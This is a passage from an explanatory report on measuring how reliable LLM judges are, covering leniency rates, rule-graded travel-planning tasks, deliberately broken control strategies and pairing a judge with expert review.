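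Zhu recommends also calculating any such coefficient on the correct labels, and reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and rejects each item. Haiku accepted 10.4 percent of the missing claims but rejected 0.1 percent of those present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those items could remove much of the leniency.

### Rule-based checks

A program can check some parts of feasibility without a judge. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 800 travel-planning tasks that a program can grade with fixed rules. The program checks that every flight and hotel exists, that the traveller can get from one place to the next in time, and that the total cost stays within budget. In 267 of the tasks, no valid trip exists, and the right response is to refuse and give the reason. People verified a reference answer for every task, and the program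 gives all these answers full marks, so it can recognize at least one good answer to each task.

The best model, GPT-5.6, produced a completely valid plan for 46.2 percent of the 533 solvable tasks. It met eight of the nine kinds of requirement at least 86.7 percent of the time, but met travellers' unstated needs, such as facilities for a disabled passenger, only 46.3 percent of the time. Averaging the nine scores would have hidden how often whole plans failed.

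These rules are reliable because the travel world is artificial. Every flight and hotel is in a database of 212,530 invented records, so anything missing from it doesn't exist. Qi and colleagues didn't run an LLM judge on the same plans, so the results don't show how many errors the rules prevented. For real strategies, a program could check sums, deadlines, and whether a cited statute or form exists, but not whether a court would accept the argument. It would also apply any mistaken rule every time.

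### Deliberately broken controls

A researcher can mix strategies she knows are broken into the batch and count how many of the broken ones the judge approves. This measures the false-positive rate with the same judge, prompt and format she uses for the real strategies. The estimate is imprecise unless she includes a fair number of broken strategies. If a judge rejects all of 20, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 14 percent. O3's 12 approvals out of 36 are consistent with a rate from 20 to 50 percent.

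Controls that are too easy make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the chatbot test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, and the share of the possible improvement rose from 21 to 67 percent. The judge was no better at choosing between similar answers. It correctly ordered 98 percent of the pairs that included an unhelpful answer, but only 68 percent of the pairs of similar answers that it scored differently.

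Good controls therefore resemble the strategies the generator writes. The tax experts' method of changing one step of a working plan suits this well. For hidden-city ticketing, a control could break the plan by adding a checked suitcase or booking a round trip. The batch should also contain a few strategies known to work, because a judge that rejects everything would pass a test made only of broken strategies.

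### Expert review of the top-ranked strategies

The judge can also shortlist strategies for an expert to choose from. The table uses the same normal model to estimate how much this could help. It assumes 100 strategies, a judge whose scores correlate at 0.35 with true quality, and an expert who reads ten strategies and picks the best. The fallible expert's grades correlate at 0.6 with true quality, and her errors are unrelated to the judge's.

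| How the strategy is chosen | Expected quality, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| Judge's top score | 0.9 |
| Fallible expert, ten random strategies | 0.9 |
| Fallible expert, judge's top ten | 1.4 |
| Perfect expert, ten random strategies | 1.5 |
| Perfect expert, judge's top ten | 2.1 |
| Perfect judge, all 100 strategies | 2.5 |

A weak judge and a fallible expert do much better together than either does alone, because each catches some of the other's mistakes. The gain shrinks if they make the same mistakes.

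Experts could instead review the strategies the judge is least sure about. In Landesberg's data, a small gap between the top scores poorly predicted which prompts needed a human decision. Disagreement between repeated runs of the judge was a better predictor, but captured only 26 percent of the benefit of ideal choices. Landesberg considers reviewing random cases a strong alternative when the stakes are low.

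In any case, it helps if the expert also reads ten or twenty strategies drawn at random from outside the top ten. She can then begin to estimate how many strategies in the whole batch work and how many good ones the judge ranked too low.
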